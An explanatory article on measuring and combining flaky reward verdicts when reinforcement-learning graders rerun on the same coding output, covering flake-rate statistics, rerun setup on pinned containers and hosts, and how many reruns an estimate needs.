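# Grading the same output more than once: measuring flaky reward verdicts and combining them

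## Why a grader can disagree with itself, and what reruns can show

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it attempt tasks and adjusting it according to a reward for each attempt. In coding tasks, the reward usually comes from a test suite. The model writes a patch, which gets 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Suppose the suite runs three times on an unchanged patch and the results are pass, fail, pass. The training program still needs a single number for that patch, and one could argue for 1, 0 or two thirds.

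Even a correct answer can get different verdicts on different runs. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran the tests of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. On one task, the benchmark's own reference solution, a patch known to be correct, failed one of three runs under identical settings.

A grader is the program or model that checks an attempt and returns a verdict. It may be a test suite, a proof checker or a second language model acting as a judge. An output is one finished attempt by the policy (the model in training), and it stays unchanged during grading. A rerun means running the same grader again on the same output. Grading a new output from the policy is not a rerun, because the new output could itself change the verdict.

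Each output has a pass probability, q, the chance that a single grading run passes it. Its flake rate, min(q, 1−q), is the chance that a run returns the less frequent verdict. This rate ranges from 0, when every run returns the same verdict, to 0.5, when passing and failing are equally likely. A task's flake rate is the average over a stated set of outputs. A rate is more useful here than a label of "flaky" or "not flaky". Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2024), in *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?*, took this view of the tests for SAP HANA, a large commercial database, because earlier work on SAP HANA had found that most of its system tests show some flakiness if they run often enough.

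Published figures use several similar measures that are easy to confuse. For an output with q = 0.9, the flake rate is 10%, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1−q) = 18%, and three runs are not unanimous 27% of the time.

These numbers don't measure whether a verdict is right, which depends on what the task's designer wanted. A false pass is a passing verdict on an output the designer would want to fail, and a false failure is a failing verdict on an output the designer would want to pass. The more common terms, false positive and false negative, can mislead because papers define "positive" differently. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, count a rewarded wrong answer as a false positive. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, uses "positive" for a detected defect, so a false positive is good work rejected.

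Rad and colleagues combine the two error rates into one number, Youden's index:

J = 1 − (false-pass rate) − (false-failure rate)

A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader with J = 0 passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information, and one with J below 0 passes bad outputs more often than good ones. In an example from Jarmak, experts label 120 outputs, 40 as defective and 80 as acceptable. The grader passes 8 of the defective outputs and rejects 12 of the acceptable ones, so its false-pass rate is 20%, its false-failure rate is 15% and its J is 0.65.

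### Where a changed verdict comes from

The most familiar source of disagreement is randomness in the grader itself. If a test allows ten seconds for a calculation that takes a patch nine and a half, a slightly slower machine can turn a pass into a fail. Slow tests were flakier in the SAP HANA data. Berndt and colleagues repeated the tests on fixed versions of the code and found a correlation of 0.79 between average running time and flakiness rate. (They computed it over twelve groups of tests sorted by duration, which gives a tighter fit than single tests would.) Load on the testing machines showed no correlation with flakiness, so a busy cluster did not explain the result. For training, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) proposes adding 5 to 50 milliseconds to each test's recorded duration in saved outputs and counting the verdicts that flip, though this check had not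 been run for lack of time.

Test order can also change a verdict. If one test creates a settings file and another needs that file, the second passes only when it runs after the first. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber and Lukasczyk, 2021) attributes 59% of the 7,571 flaky tests it found to order dependence and another 28% to problems in the test infrastructure. Network access and random numbers account for most of the rest. The most common cause varies by language. Studies reviewed in *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) found that it was concurrency in JavaScript and in Android applications. Order dependence makes verdicts vary only if the order changes between runs, however. A grader that always runs its tests in the same order will return the same verdict each time, even if that verdict is wrong.

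A language-model judge draws each word of its verdict from a probability distribution. Developers usually try to suppress this randomness by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls the spread of the draw, to zero, but some variation remains. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four such judges by giving each the same pairs of answers ten times. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned different verdicts in 0.13% of pairs of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 5%. The suspected causes involve how cloud servers batch requests, which can change the rounding of sums inside the model, but Ayyagari did not isolate them.

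Overall scores can hide this. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. For a leaderboard, only the overall score may matter. In training, the 21.2% matters more because each verdict becomes the reward for a particular output, though a win, tie or loss has more room to change than a pass or fail. Some judges are much steadier. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a Claude Opus 4.8 judge classified 774 agent runs eight times each on byte-identical input and was unanimous on 91.1% of them.

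In other cases the grader does the same thing every time, and the variation comes from the output being graded. Consider a patch that starts two threads, each of which reads a shared counter, adds one and writes the result back. If both threads read the counter before either has written, one addition is lost and the total is 1 instead of 2. Programmers call this a race condition. A test that expects 2 will pass or fail depending on the timing of the threads, and its failures correctly indicate a bug. A designer who wants reliable code would regard every pass as a false pass, even if nine runs in ten pass.

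The failed reference solution in SWE-bench Pro falls somewhere between a random grader and a random output. The failing run logged a crash in the code of Teleport, the project under repair. Ding and colleagues found that two other patches had each failed one run with the same crash and passed all the others. They did not establish the cause, but since three patches met the same crash, it is more likely to be in the project's existing code or its environment than in the patches. A policy that lost its reward this way would be penalized for a bug it had not written.

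Reruns cannot reveal the remaining possibility, a stable error, which is a wrong verdict that recurs on every run. One task in SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, requires a tool to read Python type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem under any other function name fails on the import every time. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 35.5% of 138 audited tasks had tests that require such unstated details. The auditors had picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

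Stable errors can also let wrong outputs pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes tests in SWE-Bench Pro that check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers identified this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and an automated review did so in 4.1%.

Ding and colleagues found fewer flaky verdicts than persistent disagreements when they regraded 1,929 recorded evaluations from the archive of a self-improving coding agent. They graded each patch six more times, three times with ample processing power and three times with very little. Only two evaluations gave mixed verdicts under the normal settings, while for another 23, all six runs contradicted the recorded verdict. Not all 23 are errors. Seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which the sealed-off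 containers could not reach. The last seven had no identified cause, and those disagreements disappeared when the runs moved to a second machine.

So q depends on the output, the grader and the machine. For example, a test that needs a web page is flaky on a bad connection and always fails with no connection. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) likewise argues that flakiness in software testing generally is not a fixed property of the test's code.

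### Agreement is not correctness

Reruns let us estimate q, and therefore the flake rate, but they cannot show whether the correct verdict is pass or fail. The invented patches below illustrate this.

| Output | Verdict the designer wants | q | Flake rate | Chance that one verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound patch, ordinary tests | pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound patch close to a time limit | pass | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
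| Patch with a race condition | fail | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sound patch without the expected function name | pass | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who has only the reruns can't tell apart the two patches with a flake rate of 0.1, though a single verdict is wrong 10% of the time for one and 90% of the time for the other. The patch that the grader always gets wrong has a flake rate of zero, as does the patch it always gets right.

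Jarmak points out that two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time and are useless. Such a grader has no false failures and a false-pass rate of 1, so its J and flake rate are both 0. A subtler case is a language model judge that favours whichever answer comes first, and does so on most repeats. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats this kind of bias separately from run-to-run instability because the bias can skew the majority verdict even over many trials.

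What closes the gap is a set of outputs whose correct verdicts are known from some other source, such as expert review. The false-pass rate is then the average of q over the outputs that ought to fail, and the false-failure rate is the average of 1−q over those that ought to pass. It follows that

J = (average q of outputs that should pass) − (average q of outputs that should fail)

For the four patches in the table, this comes to 0.63 − 0.90 = −0.27. The set is contrived and far too small for a real estimate, but its average flake rate is only 5%, and a team that looked only at that rate would think the grader was working well. Reference solutions supply some of the labels with little work, since each should pass, but testing them reveals little about how the grader treats valid alternatives. Ding and colleagues built an offline grader that had only the software packages needed by the reference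 solutions of 11 selected tasks. It passed all 11 reference solutions but rejected 6 of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted, and it rejected each of the six in all three runs. All six passed every run once their own packages were available.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, call an error random if it occurs regardless of what the output contains, and systematic if it depends on some property of the output, such as a keyword. This distinction is separate from whether the verdict changes between reruns. They describe an experiment in which a grader wrongly rewarded a certain trigger only half the time, so this systematic error would look flaky in reruns. Random errors can also be stable, as when an answer key contains a mistake unrelated to the outputs and produces the same wrong verdict on every run.

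### From verdicts to training

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method for training language models on rewards of this kind. It works by comparison. For each task the policy produces a group of several outputs, and the grader assigns each one a reward. The method then computes a group-relative advantage for every output, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the rest of the group:

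Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Older methods often train a second network to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

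*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an example with four outputs and rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Because the mean and standard deviation are computed from the whole group, a flaky verdict on one output also shifts the advantages of the others.

If all four outputs had passed, or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero, so the policy would get no learning signal from reward. Gupta and Joshi note that such uniform groups are common even with a correct grader, and that some variants of GRPO discard them. Another variant leaves out the division by s, which would make the advantages in the example 0.5 and −0.5.

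The formula takes one reward per output, so the k verdicts from k grading runs must be combined. Mean-of-k sets the reward to the share of runs that pass. Majority-of-k sets it to 1 if more than half of the runs pass, and to 0 otherwise. Worst-of-k takes the lowest verdict, so an output graded pass or fail must pass every run. Software build systems usually use retry-until-pass instead, where one pass in up to k runs is enough. Berndt and colleagues put the computing time for restarts after flaky failures at 500 hours a day for one stage of SAP HANA's testing. For the patch that went pass, fail, pass, mean-of-3 gives 2/3, majority-of-3 gives 1 and worst-of-3 gives 0. Retry-until-pass also gives 1, but it would have stopped after the first run and never recorded the failure.

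## Setting up reruns so that they measure the grader

The verdicts must come from the grader that training will use, whichever rule turns them into a reward. The output and the grader's tests, software and settings should stay the same across reruns. Anything that changes between grading runs during training, such as the machine, its load or the time of day, should also change between reruns. Otherwise the reruns estimate the pass probability only for the particular conditions in which they were run.

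### Fixing the output and the grader

The first step is to save the output as a file and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do. The next step, repeated before each run, is to hash the copy the grader is about to read and check that the two hashes match.

Ding and colleagues needed such a check when they regraded the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent. The original grader had removed any edits to test files and to one configuration file before testing, so the agent's patches differed from what was tested. Comparing file sizes and checksums revealed the difference. Once the regrading applied the same filter, all 6,006 patches matched. Regrading from saved test logs would have missed the problem because it doesn't use the patches.

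An archive may not hold enough information for this check. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents configure deployment environments, had 90 archived runs of reference solutions, three for each of 30 tasks. For 23 of the tasks, the fingerprint of the task files in the first run differed from that in the other two, which left 67 comparable runs. The archive had no fingerprints of the full submissions or of the shared grader. A later trial on one task did record hashes of the task, grader and submission before and after three fresh deployments, and all 13 checks passed each time.

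The next step is to pin the container image, the tests and the parser. A container image is a packaged copy of the operating system and software that the tests need. Teams often refer to an image by a tag such as `latest`, but the image's maintainers can point the tag at a new build at any time. Maintainers did this in August 2026 for all 200 task images that correspond to the Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluations. A digest, which is a hash of the image, always identifies the same build.

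The parser is the code that turns a test log into a verdict. Version 5.0.2 of SWE-bench's grading software found no usable results in any of the 6,006 archived logs, because it looks for markers around the test output and the older logs don't have them. After Ding and colleagues added the markers, every verdict was the same as before. A team that upgraded its parser halfway through a set of reruns could have mistaken the missing results for a sudden failure of every output.

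Even a pinned image can download software that changes. Version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, used pinned images, but outside dependencies later changed in nine of its 89 tasks. Local copies of the packages prevent this. If the training grader uses the network, the reruns should too, so that they include the effect of bad connections. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now distinguish grader changes, which require regrading stored outputs, from changes to the agent environment, which require collecting new attempts.

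Each run should also start in a fresh container, so that a file or process left over from one run cannot affect the next. Cleaning a used container thoroughly is difficult. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes a pipeline that resets the project's files with Git but keeps the files that Git ignores, because some of them are compiled parts of the project and the tests cannot load the package without them. The same reset would also keep anything an earlier run had left among the ignored files. A fresh copy of the image includes the compiled files without those leftovers.

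### Running under training conditions

A grader can behave differently when it shares a busy machine with hundreds of others than when it has the machine to itself. In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023) ran the test suites of 52 projects 300 times under each of several resource limits. One test, which runs a small program under a processor-time limit, failed 2 of 300 runs with four processor cores and 80 of 300 with a tenth of a core. Of the flaky tests they found, 46.5% had failure rates that depended significantly on resources. Processor time mattered most, followed by memory, while disk and network mattered much less.

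The SAP HANA data showed no such link with load, so the effect varies between test suites. Still, copying the processor and memory limits from training, along with the number of graders that run on a machine at once, takes little effort. Reruns on an idle machine can miss failures that occur under load. In *FDE-Bench*, checks of reference solutions failed on a crowded host and then passed on an idle one.

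Container systems have two memory settings, the amount they reserve for a container and the amount at which they kill it. If the two are equal, a brief spike in memory use ends the run. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, infrastructure errors on Terminal-Bench 2.0 affected 5.8% of tasks when both settings equalled the benchmark's stated requirements, 2.1% with three times the headroom and 0.5% with no cap. These figures cover the agents' own work as well as the grading, so they don't give a crash rate for graders alone. Reruns should copy both settings from training, because a rerun with no memory cap would miss crashes that will happen in training.

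The runs should then go to different hosts at different times. Ten runs in a row on one machine share its processor, its other workloads and any temporary fault. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model service's response time varied too, though it had not measured the effect formally. Mixing the runs in random order also helps when comparing two settings, because a slow hour then affects both. Ding and colleagues did this in their SWE-bench Pro study.

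### Logging runs, crashes and timeouts

Every run needs its own log entry, because q cannot be recovered from a stored majority or from the final verdict after retries. The pipeline in *Before They Can Solve* records the patch or its hash, the grader's command and environment, the verdict, and a separate status for infrastructure errors. Logging the host, start time and duration also helps, because some faults show up only when the runs are sorted by these fields.

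A crash or timeout should have its own status, at least until someone knows the cause. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats an evaluation that could not finish, or a run in which the system killed a process, as having no outcome, and reruns it. That is reasonable when a machine has broken down, but a patch that uses up all the memory has arguably failed. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs interrupted by outside services or cancelled infrastructure, but still scores runs in which the agent itself exhausted the memory. The exit code alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, because code 137 shows only that something killed the process.

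Whether crashed runs are excluded or counted as failures can change the estimate of q a great deal. Suppose a patch passes six of ten runs and runs out of memory in the other four. The estimate is 1 if the crashes are excluded and 0.6 if they count as failures. A crash that recurs with the same patch on several hosts probably comes from the patch, while simultaneous crashes of unrelated outputs on one host probably come from the host. Until the cause is clear, it is best to report both estimates.

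Infrastructure errors can distort solve rates when they aren't separated from the model's own failures. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compared four initial test passes of the same model, whose solve rates differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. Excluding tasks that had not executed reduced the difference to at most 0.8 points and changed individual solve rates by 0.6 to 5.2 points.

### Which outputs to regrade

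It makes sense to rerun the reference solution first. If it fails some runs, the environment or the tests are unstable, and if it fails all of them, the setup probably contains a consistent error. An empty attempt, meaning the project with no changes, should fail every run. If it passes, the grader is accepting a project that hasn't been fixed. Ding and colleagues ran both three times on 120 SWE-bench Pro tasks without network access, and 113 tasks gave the expected results. In four others, the tests ran out of memory. Two reference solutions failed under every setting, and one failed only without network access, because it could not download its packages.

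These two controls are easy to run, but they test only the extremes. Training uses outputs from the current policy, which may be slower than the reference solution, start more threads or depend on other packages. A team can find flakiness from these causes only by regrading those outputs. The sample should include both passes and failures. Many software teams rerun only failures, which can reveal outputs that failed by chance but not outputs that passed by chance.

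Ding and colleagues took 112 patches that SWE-bench Pro had officially rejected and graded each one nine times. One Python patch failed eight runs and passed one under the same settings, so the pass may have been luck. Grading a reference solution or an empty attempt would not have revealed this. Another nine patches passed every run, so the regrading did not reproduce their official rejection.

Regrading a sample need not take much compute. Shen and colleagues store each verdict under the hash of its patch, so that identical patches are graded only once, and then regrade a random 10% of the distinct patches. They found no disagreements in 46 such checks, though the true disagreement rate could still be a few percent. The sample should be renewed as training goes on, because the average flake rate will change if the policy learns, for example, to write multithreaded code.

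### The Darwin Gödel Machine re-execution

Ding and colleagues used most of this procedure when they re-executed the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive in October 2026. The archive holds 6,006 evaluations of 245 versions of the agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the verdicts determined which version counted as best. They regraded 1,929 of these evaluations six times each, three times with ample processing power (four processor cores) and three times with a quarter of a core. Every run had a fresh container with 8 gibibytes of memory and no network. The 11,574 runs took 69 container-hours, or about 21 seconds each.

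The study distinguished instability, where runs under the same settings disagree with one another, from drift, where the archived verdict differs from the majority of the new ones. For two later comparisons, it repeated the work on a second machine and then on that same machine with rebuilt images.

| Comparison | Evaluations that differ | Share of 1,929 |
|---|---|---|
| Three four-core runs with one another | 2 | 0.10% |
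| Four-core majority with quarter-core majority | 2 | 0.10% |
| Archived verdict with four-core majority | 23 | 1.19% |
| Majority on first machine with majority on second | 10 | 0.52% |
| Majority with pinned images and with rebuilt images | 16 | 0.83% |

The two unstable evaluations both came from one task in Sphinx, a documentation tool, and were the only two whose majority verdict changed when processor time was cut to a sixteenth. Drift affected 23 evaluations, more than ten times as many, but rerunning them only on that machine would have given every one a flake rate of zero.

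The seven unexplained cases of drift were all on one task from the web framework Django. Together they passed all 42 runs on the first machine and failed all 42 on the second, where the logs contained database errors like those in the original archive. The project versions, patch hashes and exit codes from applying and testing the patches matched throughout, and it isn't clear which verdict is right.

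Reruns on one machine miss this because whatever differs between machines stays the same in all of them. Let q_h be an output's pass probability on host h. Repeated runs on that host estimate q_h, but a training system that picks hosts at random gives the output a pass probability equal to the average of q_h over hosts. Two runs then disagree more often if each gets its own randomly chosen host than if they share one, and the gap is

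(disagreement on separately chosen hosts) − (disagreement on a shared host) = 2 × variance of q_h

Suppose that half the hosts in a cluster behave like the first machine on the Django task and half like the second. Two runs on the same host never disagree, while two runs on separately chosen hosts disagree half the time. The variance of q_h is 0.25, which accounts for the whole difference between these rates. A hundred reruns on either machine alone would still have given a flake rate of zero. Six runs, two on each of three hosts, would give a rough estimate of both kinds of disagreement.

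The rebuilt images changed the majority verdict in 16 evaluations. Eight of these were on the astronomy library Astropy, and they failed every run with the old images and passed every run with the new ones. The two sets of images have different versions of the test runner pytest, and the old logs show errors in the test suites, but Ding and colleagues did not test whether the version was responsible. Pinning the image is still right, because training normally uses one image at a time. But a flake rate measured on one image may not hold for the next, so the sample needs to be regraded when the image changes.

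*A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across a much wider range of environments. It tested 116 projects in nine combinations of operating system and version of the JavaScript runtime Node.js, with ten runs in each. In 65 projects, results depended on the operating system, the Node.js version or the browser, whereas only five had flakiness from other causes. Most of the environmental failures appeared on the first run after the environment changed, so further runs in the same environment added little. A training cluster is far more uniform than a mix of Windows, macOS and Linux, so these proportions won't carry over to one.

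None of this drift affected the Darwin Gödel Machine's main results. Its best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, and that lead held in every comparison. This was partly luck, because the drift in the two versions' scores canceled out. Training has no such margin for drift, because every verdict counts separately.

### Exact repeats and rewording for judges

For a language-model judge, the model version, instructions, sampling settings and exact text of the output stay fixed across reruns. Reruns should use the same serving system as training, because the order and batching of requests can affect the results. In *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, Hu, Huang and colleagues explain that the training library verl can remove this variation by making the reward model handle one request at a time. That slows training so much that they recommend it only for debugging,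 regression tests and research. Reruns in this mode would make the judge look steadier than it is in normal training.

Exact repeats may also miss larger changes in score that appear when the same content is presented differently. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had three judges score 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, with the temperature at zero. Each judge scored every plan five times unchanged, and then scored 55 versions that differed in order, formatting or wording but were meant to keep the same content and quality. Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores on every exact repeat. When the wording changed, the variance of its scores ranged from 0.12 to 1.72, depending on the number of travellers and the quality of the plan. The highest figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which is large given that poor plans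 averaged only about 3. Language models wrote some of the versions and may have accidentally changed the quality of a few, which would have added to the spread.

The other two judges, Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, varied even on exact repeats. For medium-quality plans with five travellers, DeepSeek's scores varied more between repeats (1.77) than between wordings (1.46). A team therefore needs to measure the two kinds of variance separately. Averaging repeated scores reduces the variance between repeats but not the variance between wordings, because a reworded plan is a different output. If one wording lowers a plan's score by a point every time, averaging won't remove that error. This matters in training because the outputs in a group are never worded alike, and the judge may rank them partly by presentation.

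A judge can also give the same wrong answer every time. Shen and colleagues asked judges to find the first mistake in 20 agent runs, three times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times for 19 runs, while OpenAI's o3 did so for only 5. But on 10 other runs, all successful, GPT-6 Astra reported a mistake in 8 and o3 in 3.

### Signs that the setup is wrong

Reused results are the easiest fault to recognize. If a rerun finishes in almost no time, the grader has probably returned a stored verdict. The programming language Go does this by default when it tests a list of packages: it stores successful results but not failures, unless the user adds an option such as `-count=1`. When containers share that store, an output that fails gets a real second run, but once it passes it keeps passing. The expected share of passes in k runs then rises from q to

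1 − [(1−q) + (1−q)² + … + (1−q)ᵏ] / k

For an output with q = 0.5, five runs would show 81% passes on average. In the log, any failures would come first, followed only by passes.

Failures that come in bursts are another warning sign. If 10 of 100 runs fail and all ten started within the same few minutes or on the same host, the likely cause is an outage rather than an output with q = 0.9. The 100 runs also provide less information than 100 independent runs would, because the ten failures are roughly one event.

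A flake rate of zero can be suspicious if the tests have been flaky before. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, used a different machine to rerun 137 Python tests that earlier researchers had found to be flaky for reasons other than test order. Each test ran 100 times normally and up to 100 times with Shaker, which puts artificial load on the processor and memory. Only 62 tests (45%) passed at least once and failed at least once. Another 61 passed every time, and most of the rest had too few completed runs to judge.

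Adding load with Shaker made little difference overall, with 51 tests flaky under load and 49 without it. Some tests did fail more often under load. One that checks that a one-second pause is accurate to within ten milliseconds failed 6 of 100 runs under load but none on an idle machine. Another that waits for two web requests to appear in a log failed 51 runs under load and none without. Many of the others depended on random numbers or the network, which extra load would not affect.

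Leal and colleagues suggest a further reason why so many tests seemed stable: they ran each test alone, while the earlier researchers had run whole test suites. A test that fails because other tests use the same files or compete for the processor cannot fail that way when it runs alone, however often it is rerun. Rerunning only a suspect test is quicker but misses these failures, so each rerun used to estimate q for the grader has to include the full set of tests that the grader uses.

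## How many reruns an estimate needs

The number of reruns depends on what a team wants to know about an output. If an output fails 5% of its runs, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Estimating that failure rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 runs, and showing that it is below a tolerance of 6% takes more than 3,000. These figures assume that runs are independent, so that a failure on one run doesn't make a failure on the next more likely. Runs that share a machine often break this assumption, and they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

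### Is the output flaky at all?

Let p be the output's flake rate, and suppose that its usual verdict is a pass. The chance that n runs all pass is (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

Showing that an output is flaky requires seeing both verdicts, so the exact chance of detecting flakiness in n runs is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ − pⁿ, where pⁿ is the chance that every run fails. That last term is negligible unless n is very small. If we ignore it, the chance of detection reaches 0.95 at n = ln 0.05 / ln(1−p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

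| Flake rate | Detected in 3 runs | Detected in 10 runs | Detected in 100 runs | Runs for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 27% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 40% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 9.6% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

The search can stop as soon as both verdicts have appeared, which saves runs on the flakiest outputs. But the share of failures at that point is a poor estimate of the flake rate. If a team stops at the first failure of an output with p = 0.1, the share averages 26%, because a failure on the first or second run gives a share of 1/1 or 1/2.

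An output that gets the same verdict on every rerun may still be flaky, because a later run could disagree. Once two runs have disagreed, no number of further runs can show that the output is stable, so estimates based on few reruns tend to undercount flaky outputs. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) describes the same problem in database testing, where some failures labelled as persistent would have passed on a later rerun.

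### Is the flake rate below a tolerance?

After n identical verdicts, the usual upper limit on the flake rate is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When every run gives the same verdict, the 95% upper confidence bound on the flake rate is 63% after 3 runs, 26% after 10 and about 3% after 99. Since a flake rate cannot exceed 50%, three identical verdicts rule out nothing at this level of confidence. An output that passes and fails equally often will produce three identical verdicts a quarter of the time. This is a weakness of the three-run filters that some training pipelines use.

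The formula also gives the number of clean runs that a tolerance requires, which is again 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. However, requiring a clean record often rejects good outputs. An output with a true flake rate of 1% has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs. Allowing one failure in 93 runs, or two in 124, gives the same protection against outputs above 5% and raises the good output's chance of acceptance from 55% to 76% or 87%, respectively. Outputs close to the tolerance need far more runs. If the true rate is 5% and the tolerance is 6%, a team needs about 3,300 runs for an 80% chance of showing that the output is within the tolerance.

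*Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) applies a tolerance of this kind to 123 tests of programs that draw random numbers. Most of the tests could flake in theory, but only six did in 200 runs each. For each of the other 117, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the flake rate at 95% confidence. The study's target was 99.9% confidence, which raises the limit to about 3%.

### How large is the flake rate?

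Suppose that x of n runs fail, and let f = x/n. The simplest 95% interval, f ± 1.96√(f(1−f)/n), breaks down for rare failures. With no failures in ten runs it has a width of zero, as though ten runs had proved the output stable. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, it is

[f + z²/(2n) ± z√(f(1−f)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval is more cautious than the Wilson interval. It contains the true failure probability at least 95% of the time, while the Wilson interval does so about 95% of the time on average and less often for some failure probabilities. If x reruns failed, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the failure probability at which x or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the one at which x or more would.

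| Failures | Wilson interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% | 0–30.8% |
| 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% | 0.3–44.5% |
| 5 of 100 | 2.2–11.2% | 1.6–11.3% |
| 23 of 460 | 3.4–7.4% | 3.2–7.4% |

(The limits for ten clean runs are higher than the 26% above because these intervals leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end, not 5% at one end.)

A team can estimate the number of runs needed for a margin of ±d with n ≈ z²f(1−f)/d². For a 5% rate and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 460 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. An output that passes half the time needs about 2,400 runs for the same two-point margin.

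When each output has only a few runs, averaging the less frequent verdict's share across outputs underestimates the flake rate. With three runs, the expected share is q(1−q), which is only 25% for an output whose flake rate is 50%. It is better to estimate q with its interval and then convert to a flake rate.

An average over many outputs needs far fewer runs per output than an estimate for a single output. In Yorke's repeated comparison, 21.2% of outcomes changed, with a Wilson interval of 17.8% to 25.0%. That is precise enough for many purposes, although two runs provide almost no information about any one prompt.

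Regrading the same outputs more times does little to improve such an average. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on VerifyBench, a benchmark for answer checkers, ten ratings per item gave only as much information about a judge's average error rate as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The judges' error rates differed greatly between items, so grading a new item gave more information than rating an old one again. These figures don't apply to estimating q for a single output.

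### What large rerun studies found

Real tests often flake so rarely that it takes hundreds of runs just to detect the flakiness. Gruber and Lukasczyk ran 876,186 Python tests 400 times each, 200 times in a fixed order and 200 in random orders. From each flaky test's pass and failure rates, they calculated how many runs would reveal it with 95% probability. Tests that flaked even in a fixed order typically needed 170 runs, which corresponds to a flake rate of about 1.7%, while tests that depended on order typically needed 31 random-order runs. Ten runs would find no more than a third of the tests that flaked in a fixed order and about half of the order-dependent ones.

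Detecting flakiness takes far fewer reruns once a test has failed. Most of the tests that flaked in a fixed order had at least a 95% chance of passing on the next run, so a single rerun would usually expose the failure as flaky. This works only for outputs that usually pass. If a bad patch passes one run in fifty, each rerun after a failure has only a 2% chance of revealing the flakiness, the same chance as rerunning a good patch that fails one run in fifty after it has passed.

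Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, looked for much rarer failures. They ran the tests of Qiskit Terra, a library for building and compiling quantum circuits, 10,000 times on each of 23 releases, which took about 70 processor-years. Of 27,026 distinct tests, 62 were flaky in at least one release. These 62 had a median failure rate of 0.09%, and 34 of them failed in at most 0.1% of runs. A test that fails 0.01% of the time still has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 runs.

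Kim and colleagues also account for uncertainty in the failure rates by using the lower end of the Wilson interval instead of the observed rate. For a test that failed 100 of 10,000 runs, this lowers the rate from 1% to about 0.82% and raises the number of runs planned to see it fail again from 299 to 363. For a test that failed only once in 10,000 runs, the same calculation gives about 169,000.

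Chance doesn't explain everything in these data. Release 0.45.2 had no flaky tests, while the releases just before and after it had 21 and 18. A test with the median failure rate would pass all 10,000 runs only about once in 8,000 attempts, so the code or the testing conditions had probably changed. Earlier in the project, Qiskit's developers pointed out that the first set-up ran more tests in parallel than they normally did, and the tests became less flaky when the researchers ran fewer at once.

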